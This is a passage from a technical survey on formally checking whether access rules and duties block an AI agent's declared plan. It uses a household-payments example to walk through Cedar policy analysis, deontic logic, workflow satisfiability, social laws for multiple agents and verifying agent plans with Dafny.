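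The verdict depends on who has the duty. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Obligations*, a mailing-list thread at the organisation that maintains the XACML standard, quotes the standard's requirement that a gate deny access unless it understands and can carry out every obligation attached to the decision. If the gate has the ledger duty and can write to the ledger, it makes the entry itself and the plan goes ahead. If the gate can't write there either, it refuses the payment. In the OpenID Foundation's *Obligations and Advices* (2026), a discussion about adding duties to a newer standard, one participant insists on the same rule.

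The decision is harder when the agent might gain access later. Irwin and colleagues propose assuming that everyone else fulfils their own duties, then checking whether the person in question can too. They call a state that passes this test accountable. They reject two simpler rules. Denying every action whose duty might become impossible would stop a chief executive from editing a file, because the board could in theory remove her in the next five minutes. Allowing every action whose duty might become possible would let a mailroom worker take on duties that only the chief executive can perform, because the board might promote him in time.

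The test has a weak and a strong version. Suppose the user has a duty to open the ledger to the agent at some point between 5 and 8 pm, and the agent must log the payment between 6 pm and midnight. The state is weakly accountable because the agent will have access by midnight unless the user has failed to act. Strong accountability would require access throughout the agent's window. The state isn't strongly accountable because the ledger might still be closed at 7 pm through nobody's fault. Weak accountability seems enough for software that can try again later. Irwin and colleagues mention that an even weaker version, where access exists at some moment in the window, might suit automated agents that keep checking.

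No algorithm can decide accountability for every conceivable system. The proof encodes a computer program as a chain of duties, each of which creates the next, so that an impossible duty arises exactly when the program halts. The problem is tractable under three conditions:

- Fulfilling a duty never creates another duty.
- Permissions never lapse once someone has them.
- The order of actions doesn't affect the result.

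Under these conditions, the weak test takes time proportional to n × m and the strong test n² × m, where n is the number of pending duties and m is the number of rules. If any one condition is dropped, the general problem becomes intractable. The household's daily limit violates the condition on permissions, since each payment uses up part of the allowance. An efficient check may still be possible, because Irwin and colleagues also give an efficient method for a more specific model in which actions can take rights away. Pontual, Chowdhury and colleagues, in *Toward practical authorization-dependent user obligation systems*, later measured the overhead of maintaining accountability at a gate and found it reasonable in many applications.

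The household can fix its rules by letting the agent write to the ledger, giving the logging duty to someone who already can, or exempting these payments from logging. Each option unblocks the payment, but an exemption leaves the ledger incomplete.

### When duties conflict

The ledger problem comes from a missing permission, but two rules can also conflict directly. Kagal and colleagues give an example in which one policy requires Mary to write a report and another forbids it. In standard deontic logic, these rules are O p and O(not p), which cannot both hold. Anything follows from a contradiction, so if the household's rules contained such a pair, they would also imply a duty to leak the tax folder.

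Rei's engine avoids this by setting one of the rules aside before it draws a conclusion. In Rei, Mary needs a right to write the report as well as a duty, so the conflict is between that right and the prohibition. If a priority rule ranks the right higher, she may write the report. If no specific ranking applies, the engine can use a general preference for permissions or for prohibitions. The original version of Rei first applies any preference attached to the action, then any attached to the person, and finally the policy's default, so every request gets exactly one answer.

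Dinesh and colleagues resolve the exceptions in regulations first, then test for access and conformance using the consistent set of statements that remains. A checker for household rules could do the same, so that the solver never receives a contradictory set.

Ranking can't create the permission that the ledger duty needs, because there is no competing permission to rank higher. It also leaves no record that a prohibition was overridden. Once Mary's right outranks the prohibition, the prohibition stops counting, although whoever wrote it may still think that she did something wrong.

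### Duties that apply after a breach

Some rules apply only once someone has broken another rule. Furbach and colleagues test a theorem prover on the standard example, which has four sentences. The table shows three ways to translate these sentences, where s stands for "a steals" and p for "a is punished".

| Sentence | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| a ought not to steal | O(not s) | O(not s) | O(not s) |
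| a steals | s | s | s |
| If a steals, a ought to be punished | s → O p | O(s → p) | s → O p |
| If a doesn't steal, a ought not to be punished | O(not s → not p) | O(not s → not p) | not s → O(not p) |

The English sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. No version preserves both features.

Version A is inconsistent. Since a ought not to steal, and ought not to be punished if innocent, a ought not to be punished. But a does steal, so a also ought to be punished.

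Version B is consistent, but its third line adds nothing. In every ideal world, a doesn't steal, so "if a steals, a is punished" is trivially true there. "If a steals, a gets a reward" would be true for the same reason. Worse, version B still implies that a ought not to be punished, even though a is a thief.

Furbach and colleagues prefer version C, which is consistent and implies that a ought to be punished. Here the last line is redundant, because a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false. The prover can detect such redundancy automatically by removing a line, adding its negation, and checking for a contradiction.

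The household could have a rule that the agent must tell the user if a payment remains unlogged at midnight. Translated as in version C, this rule takes effect when the breach happens and doesn't contradict the original duty. A checker must not count following this fallback as complying with the original duty. An agent that pays, fails to log the payment and then tells the user has followed the fallback rule but broken the logging rule, so the plan remains blocked.

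### Choosing the smallest violation

Sometimes every option breaks a rule and the agent still has to do something. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) designed a logic for this situation in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* ("doxastic" means concerned with beliefs). In their logic, an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Each rule has a weight, and the agent picks the decision whose broken rules have the lowest total weight.

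In one example, an emergency vehicle approaches a self-driving car from behind. The car must move right for emergency vehicles (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2). It can't detect whether there is a cyclist. Staying put would certainly break the rule with weight 1, but moving right could break the rule with weight 2, so the car stays to avoid the worse possible violation. That choice was correct given the information the car had, but wrong on the facts if there was no cyclist, because moving right would have broken neither rule.

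The two judgements always agree if the rules refer to the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are correct. One such rule forbids the car from moving right whenever it can't rule out a cyclist. When the rules have this form, finding the best decision becomes a MaxSAT problem. A MaxSAT solver satisfies every constraint that must hold and minimises the total weight of the other constraints it breaks. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the translation is correct and efficient, but they haven't yet implemented it.

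The same method can be tried on the household's payment. Suppose the duty to log a payment has weight 1 and the ban on writing to the ledger has weight 2. Paying without logging then carries a penalty of 1, paying and logging carries a penalty of 2, and not paying carries none, so the best decision is not to pay. If the household adds a duty to pay the accountant, with weight 3, the best decision is to pay without logging.

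That is useful advice for an agent that has to act, but it doesn't show whether the rules allow the user's plan. A checker can determine this by making the payment a fixed constraint and finding the lowest remaining penalty for broken rules. Here the lowest penalty is 1, so every way of paying breaks a rule and the plan is blocked. Changing the weights can change which rule the agent should break, but it can't reduce the penalty to zero as long as all the weights are positive.

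## Checking whether rules block a single action

A check in advance treats a rule set as the set of requests it allows. Two rule sets count as the same if they allow the same requests, even if they differ in every line. Duties such as the ledger rule can't be represented this way, because a set of allowed requests doesn't record what has to happen afterwards. Without that rule, the household has only its original rules, and the simpler question is whether they block a given action.

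### Floors, ceilings and liveness checks

Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, define three conditions for a rule set. Let S be the set of requests that the rule set allows, K the kind of request being checked, such as emails, and R a reference set written for comparison. The symbol ∩ gives the requests that sets share, ⊆ means "lies inside", and ∅ is the empty set.

- Ceiling: S ∩ K ⊆ R. The rules allow no request of this kind outside R.
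- Floor: R ∩ K ⊆ S. The rules allow every request of this kind in R.
- Liveness: S ∩ R ∩ K ≠ ∅. The rules allow at least one request of this kind in R.

For the household, "no tax file goes to an outsider by email" is a ceiling on emails. "The agent may read every receipt" is a floor, and "there is some way to pay the accountant" is a liveness check.

The floor corresponds to the "every way" meaning of "permitted", and the liveness check corresponds to the "some way" meaning. The rules therefore block a declared action exactly when its liveness check fails.

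Ceilings and floors are also easy to pass for bad reasons. A rule set can pass every ceiling by denying everything, or every floor by allowing everything. Any rule set also passes a floor whose reference set is empty, which can happen if its writer combined two conditions that can't both hold. Vatsa and colleagues therefore have the solver confirm that each floor contains at least one request before they use it.

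All three conditions come down to a search for a single request:

- A ceiling fails if the rules allow some request in K that R leaves out.
- A floor fails if the rules deny some request in both K and R.
- A liveness check passes if the rules allow some request in both K and R.

For a ceiling or a floor, the request that the solver finds is a counterexample that shows the user what is wrong. A liveness check passes if the solver finds a request and fails if none exists, so a failure has to be explained from the rules instead. Vatsa and colleagues deal with a similar problem, a floor whose conditions contradict one another, by deleting conditions one at a time until only a minimal contradiction remains. A household could likewise try changes to its rules one at a time until the solver finds an allowed request.

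### How the check runs in Cedar

Cedar's checker first needs a schema that lists the kinds of people and things, the attributes of each and their types, and the actions, including who can perform each action on what. In the household's schema, a file would have a folder and a yes-or-no attribute for being a receipt. An email would have a recipient. A payment would have a payee, an amount in whole dollars and the total already paid that day. For agents, much of this work can be automated. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a program that generates the schema from the descriptions of the agent's tools.

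A validator then compares the rules with the schema and rejects any that don't match, such as a rule that misspells "folder". This step affects security because, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Cedar ignores any rule that raises an error while it is deciding a request. Ignoring an allow rule only makes the decision stricter, but ignoring a prohibition can let the request through.

The validator can't rule out every error. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) lists arithmetic overflow among the possible causes, and an overflow could undo a spending limit written as a prohibition. Suppose the household had allowed all payments to listed payees and then prohibited any payment that takes the day's total above $500. Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits, and a sum that doesn't fit raises an error. If the agent has already paid $1, a payment of $9,223,372,036,854,775,807 makes the addition fail.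 Cedar then ignores the prohibition and allows the payment. Few testers would try that amount, but a solver looking for any allowed payment above $500 covers every such amount. The household's real rule is safer because the limit is part of the allowance, so the same error leads to a denial.

After validation, a compiler translates the rules into logic. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the parts of the request become unknowns and each rule becomes a formula about them. A formula can evaluate to true, false or an error, so the solver can account for rules that are ignored because they produce errors. The compiler then combines the formulas according to Cedar's decision procedure.

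In Torlak's example, an online learning platform has a rule that lets any user take a computer science course if its level is "100". The last step is to check whether this rule denies everything, which the program does by querying the solver for a request that satisfies the rule. The solver returns one in which Alice asks to take "Lean 101", a level "100" course in the computer science category. The raw answer also includes a category that contains itself, which can't happen in a real catalogue. Another component repairs such oddities so that the user sees a request that could occur under the schema.

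If no request satisfies the query, the solver has proved the property. Torlak provides machine-checked proofs that five kinds of analysis give the right answer whether the property holds or fails, provided that the solver is correct. Two of these analyses are enough to check all three conditions. One tests whether a second rule set allows everything the first allows, which handles floors and ceilings. The other tests whether two rule sets have no allowed request in common, and a liveness check passes if they share at least one. On eight example applications with 2 to 15 rules each, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 milliseconds to solve.

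In an example from Vatsa and colleagues, a musician shares an album with her band and her producer, and nobody may download a track under embargo. The researchers deleted the embargo rule by hand and ran the checks again. The check of the ceiling on downloads failed, and the counterexample was a request by the producer, who isn't in the band, to download a track under embargo.

### Getting the receipts to the accountant

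The second step of the household's declared plan was to get the receipts to the accountant. Its reference set R contains two sorts of request:

(the agent uploads a receipt to the accountant's portal) or (the agent emails a receipt to the accountant)

For the liveness check, the solver looks for a request in R that the rules allow. Uploading any receipt is such a request, because the rules let the agent upload files to the portal. The check passes, so the rules don't block this step.

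For the floor, the solver looks for a request in R that the rules deny. None of the uploads qualifies, but the emails do, since no rule lets the agent send mail. The floor fails, and the solver would return a request like this one:

| Part of the request | Value |
|---|---|
| Who acts | the household's agent |
| Action | send a file by email |
| File | "receipt-1", a receipt in the folder "Purchases" |
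| Circumstances | the recipient is the accountant |

The names are arbitrary, since the solver makes up whatever files it needs.

Suppose the household adds a rule that lets the agent email the accountant. The floor fails again, and the counterexample is now a receipt from the tax folder. The new rule fixed the first counterexample, which was an implicit denial, but this one is an explicit denial because the prohibition on emailing tax files overrides the new rule. The household can now rewrite the prohibition, or it can restrict the floor to receipts outside the tax folder, in which case the floor passes. It could also have left the rules alone and used the portal.

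The payments show why the kind of request, K, matters. "Pay the accountant $320" covers many requests, because each request also includes the total already paid that day. A floor over all of them fails. One counterexample has a previous total of $181, which the fee would raise to $501. If K contains only requests made before any other payment that day, the floor passes, and so does a floor for the $240 tax bill. Checks on single requests can't determine whether the agent can make both payments, because that depends on a sequence of actions.

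### Which condition fits which intention

The right condition depends on what the user meant.

| What the user says | Condition | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| "Get the receipts to the accountant." | liveness | The rules deny every way of doing it. |
| "Email them or upload them, as you like." | floor | The rules deny at least one of the ways offered. |
| "Never email my tax files to outsiders." | ceiling | The rules allow at least one such email. |

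A user who states a goal and doesn't care how the agent reaches it needs only the liveness check. A floor would raise a false alarm here, because the agent can finish the job even though the rules block email. The second user lets the agent choose freely between two options, so the rules must allow both. A user who means "this and nothing else" needs the same set of requests as both a floor and a ceiling, so that the rules allow exactly those requests. Any request that a user's requirements leave open is outside every floor and inside every ceiling, and the rules may allow or block it.

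Choosing the reference set takes as much care as choosing the condition, because a set that is too broad makes the liveness check too easy to pass and the floor too hard. Suppose the set for "pay the tax bill" contains payments of any amount to the tax office. The liveness check would pass if the rules allowed a $1 payment, which doesn't pay the bill. The floor would fail if the rules denied a $10,000 payment, which nobody intends to make. If the set contains exactly one request, the two checks always agree. Mistakes in writing these sets are a separate problem.

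### Earlier analysers and comparing two rule sets

This way of checking rules is about twenty years old. *Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) presented Margrave, an analyser for rules written in XACML. Margrave turns a rule set into a decision diagram, a branching series of yes-or-no questions about a request that ends in "permit", "deny" or "not applicable". The researchers tried it on a university's rules for grades, which were meant to ensure that nobody could both assign and receive the grades that go outside the university. The first version of the rules failed, and in one counterexample a student asked to receive a grade and assign one in a single request. XACML lets a request name several actions, so the student could include the illicit action with the legitimate one.

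Margrave can also compare two versions of a rule set when nobody has written a property to test. One careless revision gave teaching assistants the same rights as professors. The comparison listed eight newly allowed combinations. Four involved external grades, which the revision shouldn't have affected, so someone who read the list would have seen the mistake.

Amazon's Zelkova, from 2018, uses solvers instead of diagrams. Backes and colleagues write each property as a separate rule set, which serves as an upper or lower bound on the rules under test. Ceilings and floors developed from these bounds. One example is an upper bound that allows people to read a university department's files only from the university's own network. It also has to allow every unrelated action, so that those actions don't count as violations. The set K in the newer definitions makes it unnecessary to allow unrelated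 actions this way.

In 2018, Zelkova didn't yet show users the offending request, and its designers listed that feature as future work. Torlak reports that AWS now runs Zelkova a billion times a day. Its proofs are reliable, but it can still report a violation that no real request would cause. Cedar's designers shaped their language to avoid such false alarms. Cutler and colleagues had a proof on paper for their translation in 2024, and Torlak has since extended it to the full language and checked it by computer.

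To compare two Cedar rule sets, AWS's command-line tool tests whether each allows only requests that the other also allows. It reports one of four results: equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, where each set allows something that the other denies. It isn't always obvious from the text whether an edit makes a rule looser or stricter. In an example from AWS, a shop's rule gives a discount on orders of at least 50 items unless they include limited-edition products. An edit adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 items. The tool classifies the edited rule as more permissive because an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, even though the added condition makes the rule look stricter.

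The household should run such a comparison after adding its email rule. If the rule lets the agent email the accountant without limiting the emails to receipts, the comparison could show that the rule also allows an email with a medical record attached.

### Ask rules

Cedar answers every request with "allow" or "deny", but the household's rule on deletion does neither until a person has decided. Margrave's diagrams, with their three possible endings, suggest one solution, which is to give "ask" an ending of its own. With a solver that only handles allowed and denied requests, one can get the same information by running each check twice. The first run counts "ask" as allowed, and the second counts it as denied:

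- first run: (allow or ask) and not deny
- second run: allow and not (ask or deny)

Here "allow", "ask" and "deny" each mean that at least one rule of that type matches the request. The second run has to treat ask rules as prohibitions, because leaving them out could give the wrong result. Suppose the household also let the agent do anything in the duplicates folder. Without the ask rule, a deletion there would count as allowed, but an agent like Claude Code, which applies ask rules before allow rules, would stop and ask.

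Every request that the second formula allows is also allowed by the first. A liveness check or a floor that passes the second run therefore passes the first too, which leaves three possible outcomes. The household's rules produce all of them in liveness checks:

| Action | "Ask" counts as allowed | "Ask" counts as denied | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload a receipt | passes | passes | The agent can do this without asking anyone. |
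| Delete a duplicate scan | passes | fails | The agent can do this only if a person approves. |
| Email a receipt | fails | fails | The rules block this, whatever anyone approves. |

A checker should report the middle outcome separately from "allowed" and "blocked". The user who declared the deletion would presumably approve it, but the approval request may go to someone else or arrive when the user isn't looking. For a liveness check, the middle outcome means every available way to perform the action needs a person's approval. For a floor, it means at least one way does, and the second run's counterexample is a request that needs approval.

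For ceilings, the first run is harder to pass. If a ceiling passes only when "ask" counts as denied, only a person's refusal prevents the violation, which is weak protection. AWS warns that relying mainly on human approval leads to approval fatigue, and the participants in Yan's study approved most of what their ask rules sent them. A household that wants a limit to hold under all circumstances should require the ceiling to pass with "ask" counted as allowed.

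### What a proof covers

A proof covers every request that the schema can express and nothing else. Suppose the household's schema describes an email by its recipient and attached files. The solver can then prove that the agent can't email a tax file to an outsider. The proof would still be correct if the agent copied figures from a tax return into the text of an email, because the schema doesn't describe an email's text.

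A schema can also lose a distinction that the user cares about. In the album example, Vatsa and colleagues consider a schema that gives each user a role, such as "band member", which would let a member of any band download the album. Their system instead proposed a schema that records who belongs to which band. They point out that no later check could have caught the difference, so a reviewer has to catch it in the schema. Their checks also don't cover actions missing from the written requirements. An agent may have a tool that nobody thought of when writing the requirements, and every check could pass without covering that tool.

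When the schema changes, old proofs may no longer hold. Cutler and colleagues take a rule for a code-hosting site that covers a list of actions and split it into separate rules with one action each. The solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. They then add a new action to the schema as a subtype of one on the list. The original rule covers the new action but the split rules don't, so the versions are no longer equivalent. Someone should therefore repeat the checks whenever an agent gets a new tool.

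The proofs also assume that everything the rules and the request mention exists, and that no folder contains itself, even indirectly. Torlak notes that without the first assumption almost any interesting property would fail, because the solver could always produce a case with missing data. The guarantee therefore doesn't hold if a program passes incomplete data to Cedar while the agent is running.

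The opposite problem is a schema that can express requests that never happen. The solver may then return a counterexample that doesn't matter. The natural response is to add an assumption that rules it out, but that assumption needs as much scrutiny as a rule. When Margrave showed that a professor who was also a student could both assign and receive grades, Fisler and colleagues added the assumption that nobody is both a professor and a student. A later version of the rules let professors' family members take courses, and Margrave found the same problem with a professor married to another professor. This case can really occur, so the earlier assumption had left a gap.

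### Why the language has to be limited

A question is decidable if some procedure always reaches the correct answer in finite time. Whether two Cedar rule sets are equivalent, meaning they allow the same requests, is decidable, but equivalence is undecidable for programs in general. Rego, a popular rule language, lets rule writers define their own recursive searches and ways of combining evidence. It builds on Datalog, an older language for which equivalence is undecidable, so Cutler and colleagues expect a full analyser for Rego to be difficult to produce.

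Cedar has no loops, and its rules can't store anything between requests. They can multiply a number only by a constant, and they have only basic text matching. These limits help keep analysis decidable, but the condition that no group contains itself nearly made it undecidable. If the compiler leaves this condition out, the solver can consider an impossible case, with team A inside team B and B inside A, and report a false alarm. If the compiler applies the condition to all possible teams, the solver may run out of time or return "unknown". Cutler and colleagues observed that any given rule can refer to only a limited number of things. The compiler therefore applies the condition only to those things, which they proved is enough.

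A particular solver may not finish even when a question is decidable. Backes and colleagues found that two standard solvers couldn't answer a decidable question about a pair of short text patterns with three wildcards each. Zelkova therefore runs several solvers in parallel and takes the first answer. If they all run out of time, it returns "unknown". A checker that receives this result has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so it shouldn't tell the household that the action is either blocked or allowed.

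Cedar's restrictions seem to cause little difficulty for ordinary access rules. Cutler and colleagues rewrote the permissions of two sample applications modelled on Google Drive and GitHub, with one simplification for the GitHub example, and translated a collection of AWS sample policies by hand without much trouble. The restrictions cause more difficulty for rules about content or history. A Cedar rule can't search a file for bank details, so another program has to search the file and mark it. A rule also can't add up the day's payments. It can only compare a total that it receives with the $500 limit, so a proof that the agent never exceeds the limit holds only if the program that keeps the total is correct.

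## Checking whether rules block a plan of several steps

The household's two payments, $320 to the accountant and $240 for taxes, each pass when checked separately on a day with no earlier payments. Together they total $560, which is $60 over the daily limit.

To catch this, a checker has to carry the results of each step into the next. Let t₀ be what the agent has already paid today, t₁ the total after one payment and t₂ the total after both. The solver then has to find values that satisfy all of these conditions:

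- t₀ ≥ 0
- t₁ = t₀ + 320 and t₁ ≤ 500
- t₂ = t₁ + 240 and t₂ ≤ 500

There are none, because t₂ is at least 560. Paying the taxes first changes t₁ but not t₂. The rules therefore block the declared plan, even though they allow every request in it that concerns money.

The rules would allow the plan over two days, because the total resets each morning and the agent could pay $320 on one day and $240 on the next. Whether the rules block the plan therefore depends on its deadline, which users often leave out. This household asked for everything to happen today, so "blocked" is correct, but a helpful checker would add that one payment could wait until tomorrow. The choice of payment matters because if the tax bill is due today and the agent happens to pay the accountant first, the gate will refuse the tax payment, which carries a fee if it is late.

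The daily limit is a history-dependent rule, so whether it permits a request depends on what happened earlier. The logic of permitted sequences accounts for this by evaluating each action in the state left by the previous ones. Duties that nobody can meet also block plans whose steps look fine individually, as the ledger rule did.

### Who may do which step

Steps can also depend on each other through the people who perform them. A company may require that whoever requests a payment doesn't approve it, a rule known as separation of duty. Researchers in access control have studied such rules for almost thirty years under the name "workflow satisfiability problem". Karapetyan and Gutin (2021), in *Solving the Workflow Satisfiability Problem using General Purpose Solvers*, define it with four ingredients:

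- a set S of steps
- a set U of people
- for each step s, an authorisation list A(s) of the people who may perform it
- a set C of constraints, each of which concerns at least two steps, such as "different people must perform steps 1 and 2"

An assignment π gives each step to one person. It is valid if π(s) is on the list A(s) for every step s and π satisfies every constraint in C. The problem is to decide whether a valid assignment exists.

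The household's fourth step is to delete the duplicate scans. Suppose the user lives alone and has copied a rule from work that whoever requests a deletion may not approve it. The deletion has two steps, "request" and "approve", and only the user may perform either. The only possible assignment has the user do both, which breaks the rule. The rules therefore block the deletion even though each step has somebody who may perform it. If a second adult moves in and may also do both, there are four possible assignments, and the two that give the steps to different people are valid.

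When an agent requests a deletion because a lone user told it to, and that user then approves it, nobody has given the deletion a second look, even though two parties have taken part on paper. *The bi-objective workflow satisfiability problem and workflow resiliency* (Crampton, Gutin and colleagues, 2015) describes software agents in workflows as acting under the control of a human user, which would make the request the user's own. A checker needs information about whom the agent acts for, or it will find a valid assignment that defeats the purpose of the rule.

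Larger cases are harder to see through. Karapetyan and Gutin use a company that orders goods, with eight people, u₁ to u₈:

| Step | Who may perform it |
|---|---|
| 1. Create the order | u₁, u₂ |
| 2. Approve the order | u₂, u₃ |
| 3. Sign for the goods | u₁, u₃ |
| 4. Create the payment | u₃, u₄ |
| 5. Countersign for the goods | u₃, u₄, u₅, u₈ |
| 6. Approve the payment | u₅, u₆, u₇ |

The same person must create the order and sign for the goods. Different people must perform steps 1 and 2, steps 1 and 4, steps 3 and 5, and steps 4 and 6. One valid assignment gives steps 1 and 3 to u₁, step 2 to u₂, step 4 to u₄, step 5 to u₃ and step 6 to u₅.

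Suppose u₂ creates the order. A gate that checks only the lists will allow this at step 1, even though it makes the process impossible to finish. u₃ can approve the order and the supplier ships the goods, but then nobody can sign for them, because the constraint allows only u₂ to sign and u₂ isn't on the list for signing.

Crampton and colleagues describe a gate that avoids this. When somebody asks to perform a step, the gate treats that person as the only one authorised for it and checks whether the workflow still has a valid assignment. It would refuse u₂ at the start. Dos Santos and Ranise (2017) point out in *A Survey on Workflow Satisfiability, Resiliency, and Related Problems* that this is very inefficient, because the gate has to solve a new instance of the problem for every request.

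If no valid assignment exists, Crampton and colleagues compute a "least bad" one, with one penalty for breaking authorisations and another for breaking constraints. They keep the two penalties separate because an organisation sets its own authorisations, while constraints may come from the law. Bergé, Crampton and colleagues (2016), in *The Authorization Policy Existence Problem*, look instead for authorisations that would satisfy the constraints, within stated bounds. For the user who lives alone, this search would fail too. Changing the lists can't add a second person to the household, so the user has to drop the constraint or find someone else to approve deletions.

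### How hard the problem is

With n people and k steps there are nᵏ possible assignments, so the purchase order has 8⁶, or 262,144. The problem is NP-hard even if every constraint has the form "different people must perform these two steps", so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. This is because assigning people to steps under such constraints amounts to colouring a map, where the steps are countries, the people are colours, and each constraint is a border between two countries that must have different colours.

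Most constraints in practice are user-independent, which means that they depend only on which steps the same person performs, not on who that person is. An algorithm can therefore begin by dividing the steps into groups, one for each person. There are only 203 ways to group six steps. For each grouping that satisfies the constraints, the algorithm uses a fast matching method to try to assign every group to a different person who may perform all the steps in it. The running time grows roughly as 2 to the power k log k, where k is the number of steps, multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem. The check is therefore practical even for an organisation with thousands of employees, as long as its workflows are short. Problems like this, which are manageable when one particular quantity is small, are called fixed-parameter tractable.

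The trick fails for a rule such as "a single department must handle all of these steps", because the rule depends on which department each person works in. Complexity theorists don't expect any algorithm of this kind to exist for arbitrary constraints. Karapetyan and Gutin split such a rule into cases, one per department, and give each case its own authorisation lists. The number of cases multiplies with each additional rule, so this works if there are only a few such rules. In their experiments, general-purpose solvers with suitable formulations scaled about as well as the specialised algorithms should, which was well enough for most practical instances.

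None of this should worry a household. Two people and four steps give 16 assignments, and a program can try them all.

### When somebody is away

A workflow can be satisfiable and still depend on one person. In the purchase-order workflow, only u₁ may both create an order and sign for the goods, so the company can't buy anything while u₁ is on holiday. It could still buy things if any other single employee were away.

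A workflow is resilient if a valid assignment still exists after some number of people drop out. According to dos Santos and Ranise, Wang and Li defined three levels. In static resiliency, people may be missing before the work starts. In decremental resiliency, they may also leave partway through, and they don't come back. In dynamic resiliency, they can come and go between steps.

These properties are harder to check than satisfiability, because a valid assignment has to exist for every possible set of absentees. Fong (2018) proved in *Results in Workflow Resiliency* that the static version is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class thought to be harder than NP, and that the decremental and dynamic versions are PSPACE-complete. Crampton and colleagues found fixed-parameter algorithms for resiliency when all constraints are user-independent, so checking is again manageable for short workflows.

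For agents, resiliency mostly concerns approvals. The household's rule set allows the deletion only if a person says yes, so if only one person may answer, the plan fails whenever that person is unavailable. Other researchers have estimated how likely a workflow is to finish, given how often people are available. If the only approver answers in time on 90% of days, the deletion goes through on at most 90% of days. Adding a second approver who is equally reliable, and whose absences are unrelated to the first's, would raise that limit to 99%.

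### Rules that several agents share

Other agents can also block a plan. Suppose the user's spouse has an agent too, and the two agents share the $500 daily limit. The user's agent can pay the accountant $320 only if the other agent has spent no more than $180 that day, so no plan by the user's agent alone can guarantee the payment.

The classic treatment of this problem is *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995). Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind robots that share a building but have different programmers, and they proposed a set of rules that every robot follows, like driving on the right. This falls between programming all the robots together and letting them sort out each conflict as it arises.

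In their model, an agent moves between states by taking actions. A social law is a set of constraints, each forbidding an action in the states that meet some condition. A legal plan picks a permitted action for every state. The designer marks some states as focal states, which agents might start from or want to reach. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent in one has a legal plan that is certain to reach the other, whatever the other agents do within the law.

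A law forbidding all movement would prevent every collision between robots, but it wouldn't be useful because no robot could get anywhere. A less extreme law requires every robot to follow one fixed, snaking path through all the squares of an n-by-n grid. The robots all reach their destinations without colliding, but a trip to a nearby square can take about n² moves.

A stricter law lets each agent rely more on the results of its actions but leaves it fewer actions to choose from. The household could give each agent its own limit of $250. This would stop either agent from using up the other's money, but neither could pay the accountant's $320 in a day. Limits of $330 and $170 would guarantee that payment but leave the spouse's agent with the smaller limit.

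Finding a useful law, or establishing that there is none, is NP-complete in the number of states. It remains so if only a few transitions lead out of each state (at most about log n of them, for n states). With that limit in place, the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time if three further conditions hold:

- The number of focal states stays below a fixed constant.
- Between any two focal states there is a legal plan that always passes through the same sequence of states.
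- Between any two there is also a legal plan of at most about log n / log log n steps.

Dropping any one of these conditions makes the problem NP-complete again. The limit on plan length is severe, at about five steps for a million states, up to a constant factor. Shoham and Tennenholtz don't say how often real systems meet these conditions, but they note that a designer has to solve the problem only once, before the agents start. A household has an easier task than the designer because it already has rules. The problem is in NP, so anyone who has a law and the plans that are supposed to work under it can quickly check whether they do.

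The word "useful" has since acquired a weaker meaning. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (2025) calls a law useful if bad outcomes never occur when everyone obeys it. The ban on all movement would meet this definition if standing still does no harm, although the paper looks for laws with as few restrictions as possible. Finding such laws is NP-hard even when the agents act only once. Anyone who sees a rule set described as "useful" should check whether the term means that people can still reach their goals.

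Programs that verify a given law have existed since 2017, when researchers found a way to translate the question into an ordinary planning problem. *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to settings with chance and rewards. Each agent makes the best plan it can, assuming the others do nothing unusual. The rules are α-robust if each agent still receives at least a fraction α of the reward it planned for when everybody acts on such plans. A speed limit of 10 miles an hour would score well on α because cars would rarely interfere with each other, but the rewards would be small. So far the evaluation covers only toy environments. The measure is still a good complement to a yes-or-no check, because rules can leave a task possible but hardly worth doing.

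### Proving that an agent's plan complies

An AI agent writes its own steps instead of following a workflow that someone wrote in advance. Its plans usually contain branches because what it does next depends on what a tool returns. *Soteria*, the system by He and colleagues, uses a program verifier called Dafny to check such plans before the first tool call. Dafny translates claims about a program into formulas and tries to prove that they hold for every possible input.

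The agent writes its plan as a diagram of states connected by transitions. Each transition makes at most one tool call and may have a guard, which is a condition for taking it. A run of the plan ends in an accepting state if the task is done, or in a halting state if the agent can't safely continue. For each state s, the system computes a formula Σ(s) that describes all the values the plan's data could have at that point. It then uses Dafny to prove three properties.

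**Tool preconditions.** Every tool has a contract that lists what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. For a tool with precondition P and a transition with guard g, Dafny has to prove that

Σ(s) and g together imply P.

Suppose the household's agent looks up t, the total it has paid today, and the contract for the look-up guarantees only that t is between 0 and 500. The payment tool requires t + 320 to be at most 500. If the plan calls the tool without checking t, the proof fails because t might be 400. If the plan guards the call with "if t ≤ 180", the proof succeeds.

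**Progress.** The plan must never get stuck. It must be possible to satisfy Σ(s) for every state before the end, since otherwise the plan contains a branch that can never run. And if the guards on the ways out of a state are g₁ to gₙ, Dafny has to prove that

Σ(s) implies g₁ or … or gₙ.

The guarded payment now fails this test because if t is 181, no transition applies and the agent has nothing to do. Adding "otherwise, stop and tell the user" fixes the plan.

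Some rules concern the order of calls. In an airline example, the agent may cancel a reservation only after checking that the passenger hasn't flown any part of it. To verify this, the system keeps a log that exists only in the proof and records each relevant call's position in the sequence, inputs and result. Dafny must prove that, at every possible end state, each cancellation in the log comes after a check of the same reservation that found no flights taken. One plan from He and colleagues looks up the booking, tests whether it is less than 24 hours old and cancels it. The plan never checks for flights already taken, so Dafny rejects it before the agent runs any of it.

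Unlike a gate, the proof also covers duties. For example, one benchmark has a rule that an agent must read a file back after writing to it, so every run that reaches an accepting state must include that read.

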